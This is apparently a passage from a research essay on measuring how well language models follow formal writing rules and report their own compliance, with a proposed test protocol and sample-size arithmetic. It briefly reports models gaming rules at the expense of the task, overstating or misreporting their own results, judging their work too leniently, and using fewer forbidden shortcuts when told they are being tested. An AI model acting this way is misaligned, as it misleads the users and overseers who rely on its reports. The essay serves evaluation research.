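| Rewarded for keeping rules | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Rewarded for rules and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |

Compliance with unfamiliar rules rose by 19 points, performance in mathematics hardly changed, and general answers got worse. A developer can evidently raise compliance without raising other kinds of reliability. Compliance and other kinds of reliability might still be correlated in models not trained for such tests.

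In one example of the failure, the prompt gave a problem about the best price for potted flowers and required five particular words, six highlighted passages and at least 972 words. The model printed the required words in bold, over and over, instead of solving the problem. Adding a reward for general quality restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench.

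### Small changes to a prompt

A high score can also hide failures on nearly identical prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* gives each of IFEval's 541 prompts nine variants. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra request, and three change the rule or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten versions. Llama 3.3 70B, the best open-weight model in the test, fell from 92.1 per cent on the original prompts to 71.0 per cent on this measure. GPT-5, the best model overall, fell from 95.9 to 78.4 per cent.

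Much of that fall comes from having ten chances to fail. If Llama had passed each version 92.1 per cent of the time, independently, it would have passed all ten only 44 per cent of the time (0.921¹⁰). It did much better because its failures clustered in certain groups of prompts. Rewording was less of a problem than added requests or changed rules and tasks. Llama passed the original and all three rewordings in 88.9 per cent of groups, compared with 80.0 per cent for the original and the three added requests, and 80.6 per cent for the changed rules and tasks.

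The ranking of models also changed. Gemma 3 27B was 17th among the open-weight models on the original prompts and seventh on the stricter measure. But the models in second to eighth place were within 2.2 points of each other, which is about one standard error, so its exact position means little.

In the same study, two Qwen models rated from 0 to 9 how confident they were that they would follow a prompt before answering it. On 1,200 prompts per model, half of which the model went on to follow, these ratings predicted compliance barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.52. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity reached 0.76. Because the prompts include word limits, the test partly fills the gap in direct tests of whether models can forecast their own compliance. Like the study by Heo and colleagues, it doesn't show how overconfident the models were.

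### Other instructions and ordinary work

A model's success at following one kind of instruction may not predict its success with another. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests 1,012 instructions that go against models' habits, such as writing code without comments or giving wrong answers on purpose. Across the 22 models in its English results, scores for those two kinds were almost uncorrelated (about 0.01). DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72 out of 100 for leaving out comments and zero for wrong answers. Other pairs are more closely related. For example, models that followed instructions to put deliberate flaws into a text usually also followed instructions to give wrong answers.

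Some evidence suggests that exact compliance matters in ordinary work. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* discusses a comparison of models with human experts on work tasks. The models lost mainly because they formatted results badly or did not follow instructions exactly, rather than through factual errors.

In one recent experiment, poor compliance and poor self-assessment appeared together. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of an article from Nature Portfolio, reports that Princeton researchers gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two computer science papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. The papers' authors then scored the system's work two out of six for one paper and one out of six for the other. The system did not fully follow its instructions and reviewed its own work too leniently, but it caught its own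 fabrications and did not game its tests. One system and two papers are too few to show whether the failures are connected.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a broader test from November, in which six models did tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. If a top place on a broad set of benchmarks doesn't guarantee acceptable work, a high score on letter rules probably doesn't either.

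Several studies have found that models rate their own writing above that of others. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), this bias persists even after accounting for quality, but a model may both write in a certain style and reward it because it considers that style good. Formal rules allow a cleaner test because taste doesn't affect whether a poem follows them. A researcher can show a model one of its own poems that contains a banned letter and another writer's poem that doesn't, then ask which one follows the rule.

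Models also misjudge work unrelated to style. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round of Epoch's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes agents that tried to invent a training method and achieved at most 15 per cent of the gains of a human-designed one.

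None of these results shows a correlation between keeping formal rules and being reliable elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who compared rule-keeping with general quality in the answers of several models. The relation was most positive in Tülu 3 70B and most negative in Qwen2.5 72B, so its direction varies by model.

To test whether the results generalise, a study would have to measure many models on both formal rules and ordinary work. A correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant with six models, as in Epoch's test, but only 0.29 with 46, the number in the study of prompt variants. The researcher would also have to control for general ability, since larger and newer models tend to do better at everything. Until someone runs such a study, a pass rate on lipograms is evidence of how well a model writes lipograms and, more weakly,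 of how well it follows other exact instructions.

### Are the tests fair?

Few people need a report without the letter "e", and Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their rules may sometimes seem contrived. *Inverse IFEval* defends such tasks by comparing them with IQ tests, whose puzzles don't occur in daily life either. But IQ scores correlate with results at school and work, and tests of formal rules still lack that kind of evidence. Artificial rules do have one advantage, because a model is less likely to have practised them.

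Some failures occur because tokens hide letters and sounds, and these are weak evidence of how a model will do on other tasks. A researcher can allow for this by including rules that don't depend on spelling or sound, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase.

A model with a code tool can count exactly, so giving it one changes what the test measures, from counting to the use of a reliable method. Checking by program helps. In the study of prompt variants, a program picked a passing answer from several drafts, and Qwen3-4B with three drafts per prompt did better than Llama 3.3 70B with one. The gain levelled off at around 12 drafts. That result assumes a selector that recognises a passing draft. A model on its own has to write the check, run it on the right text (which GPT-4.1 sometimes failed to do in the test by Su and colleagues) and act on the outcome.

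People break formal rules too, as Wright's *Gadsby* and Koziev's amateur poems show. A test that ranks models against people should give both the same prompts, time and tools. The comparison matters less for self-assessment, because a false "no letter e" note under a poem misleads the reader however often human poets make the same mistake.

### A protocol

The following steps would let a researcher measure compliance, self-assessment and claims of checking on the same texts.

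1. Write new rules and mix them with familiar ones of similar difficulty. Vary the numbers, because a result can depend on them. In a pilot for *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" was enough to make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts.

2. Prove that each probe has a solution by writing one. Suppose a prompt asks for four lines about a river, with six syllables in each, no letter "a", and line endings of three, four, five and six letters. This poem meets all the rules:

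   > The river hid the sun,
   > then rose to meet the moon;
   > below, the silent stone
   > slept on through the winter.

3. Test the verifier on texts that break one rule at a time. In the last line, "a winter" breaks only the letter rule, and "slept on through winter" breaks only the syllable rule. Changing "stone" to "rock" breaks only the rule on word length. The verifier should pass the original and name the right fault in each altered version. It also needs several correct solutions by different writers, to show how often it rejects good texts, and some deliberate attempts at loopholes. A language model can help to find faulty prompts. GPT-5-mini, given the verifiers' code, caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts with planted errors.

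4. Run every probe without tools and again with a code tool, keeping the prompt, reasoning effort and token limit the same. Set the limit high and count the answers that reach it, or a result may repeat Astra's mistake of treating a shortage of tokens as a lack of ability.

5. Ask for the model's confidence before it writes and after it has finished. Being asked may prompt a model to check, so run some probes without the question and compare their pass rates.

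6. Ask the model to list each rule, state whether the text meets it and explain how it checked. Keep the wording neutral and don't mention a test. In a tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that telling the model it was in a benchmark cut its use of forbidden shortcuts from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts.

7. Save the full log of tool use, with the exact text that each check received, and compare it with the report. Look for checks that came before the last change to the poem.

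8. Have people rate the quality of the texts without knowing the verifier's verdicts. This catches answers like the bold keywords that replaced a solution to the flower problem. Language models are a poor substitute as judges. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* argues that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades, and Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes in set-up can reverse a model's verdict.

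9. Take several samples for each probe. One sample can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds half the time. *VerIF* (2025) reports that the share of IFEval prompts with at least one success was over 20 per cent higher with 64 samples than with one.

### How many probes?

With *n* probes and a pass rate of *p*, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

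If a model passes half of 50 probes, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, so its true pass rate could easily be 40 or 60 per cent. Reducing the margin to 7 points takes 200 probes, and reducing it to 5 takes 385. Even a model that passes all 50 could have a true failure rate of about 6 per cent.

Comparing two models is harder. If each answers a different set of 50 probes and passes about half, the margin of error on the difference between their pass rates is about 20 points. Giving both models the same probes narrows this margin, because models tend to fail on the same ones, as Pyatkin and colleagues found when they collected answers from five models. If the two models get different verdicts on only one probe in five, the margin falls to about 12 points.

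Repeated samples improve the estimate less than new probes do. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two answers to the same probe. Taking *m* samples of each probe multiplies the margin by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*)

If the correlation between answers to the same probe (ρ) is 0.6, taking five samples instead of one for each of 50 probes reduces the margin of error from 14 points to 11. Spreading the same 250 answers over 250 probes would reduce it to 6. A sensible design uses many probes with a few samples each, and takes 20 samples only for the probes that test whether confidence differs between good and bad texts.

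False assurance needs the largest test, because it can occur only when a text fails. At a 50 per cent pass rate, 50 probes produce 25 failures. If the model claims compliance in half of those, the margin of error on that share is 20 points. Reducing the margin to 7 points takes 200 failures, and therefore about 400 probes. If the model passed 95 per cent of the time, the same test would take 4,000 probes, so it's better to choose rules that the model breaks about half the time.

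### What each result would show

The table applies to differences larger than the margin of error, and only to the kinds of rule in the test.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model keeps familiar rules but breaks new ones of equal difficulty | It has learned particular rules, and its score on them overstates how well it follows others |
| It fails without a code tool and passes with one | It lacked a reliable way to count or inspect letters, and it can use one when it has it |
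| It has a tool, doesn't use it, and fails | It didn't use means that it had, which is the failure most likely to matter in other work |
| It fails with the tool after running a check | The check was wrong, came too early, or had no effect on the final text |
| It passes, but people rate the text as poor | It met the rule at the expense of the task |
| It forecasts a low chance of success on the probes it fails | It can predict which requests are hard for it |
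| Its confidence is the same for good and bad answers to one probe | Its confidence can't help a user choose between those answers |
| It fails and reports the broken rule | Its reports are useful even though its compliance is poor |
| It fails, reports compliance and claims no check | The assurance is false, but the model may simply have missed the fault |
| It claims to have run a check that a complete log doesn't contain | The claim of checking is false, even if the text passes |
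| It passes nearly every probe | It complies well, but the test has too few failures to show how honestly it reports them |

A single model may produce several of these results on different rules. It might use a tool to count words but not to check rhymes, or admit to a missing line but overlook a banned letter. Researchers should therefore report the figures for each kind of rule before averaging them. If a model always admitted to breaking length rules but never to breaking letter rules, and broke both equally often, its average admission rate would be 50 per cent, although the separate rates would be 100 per cent and zero.
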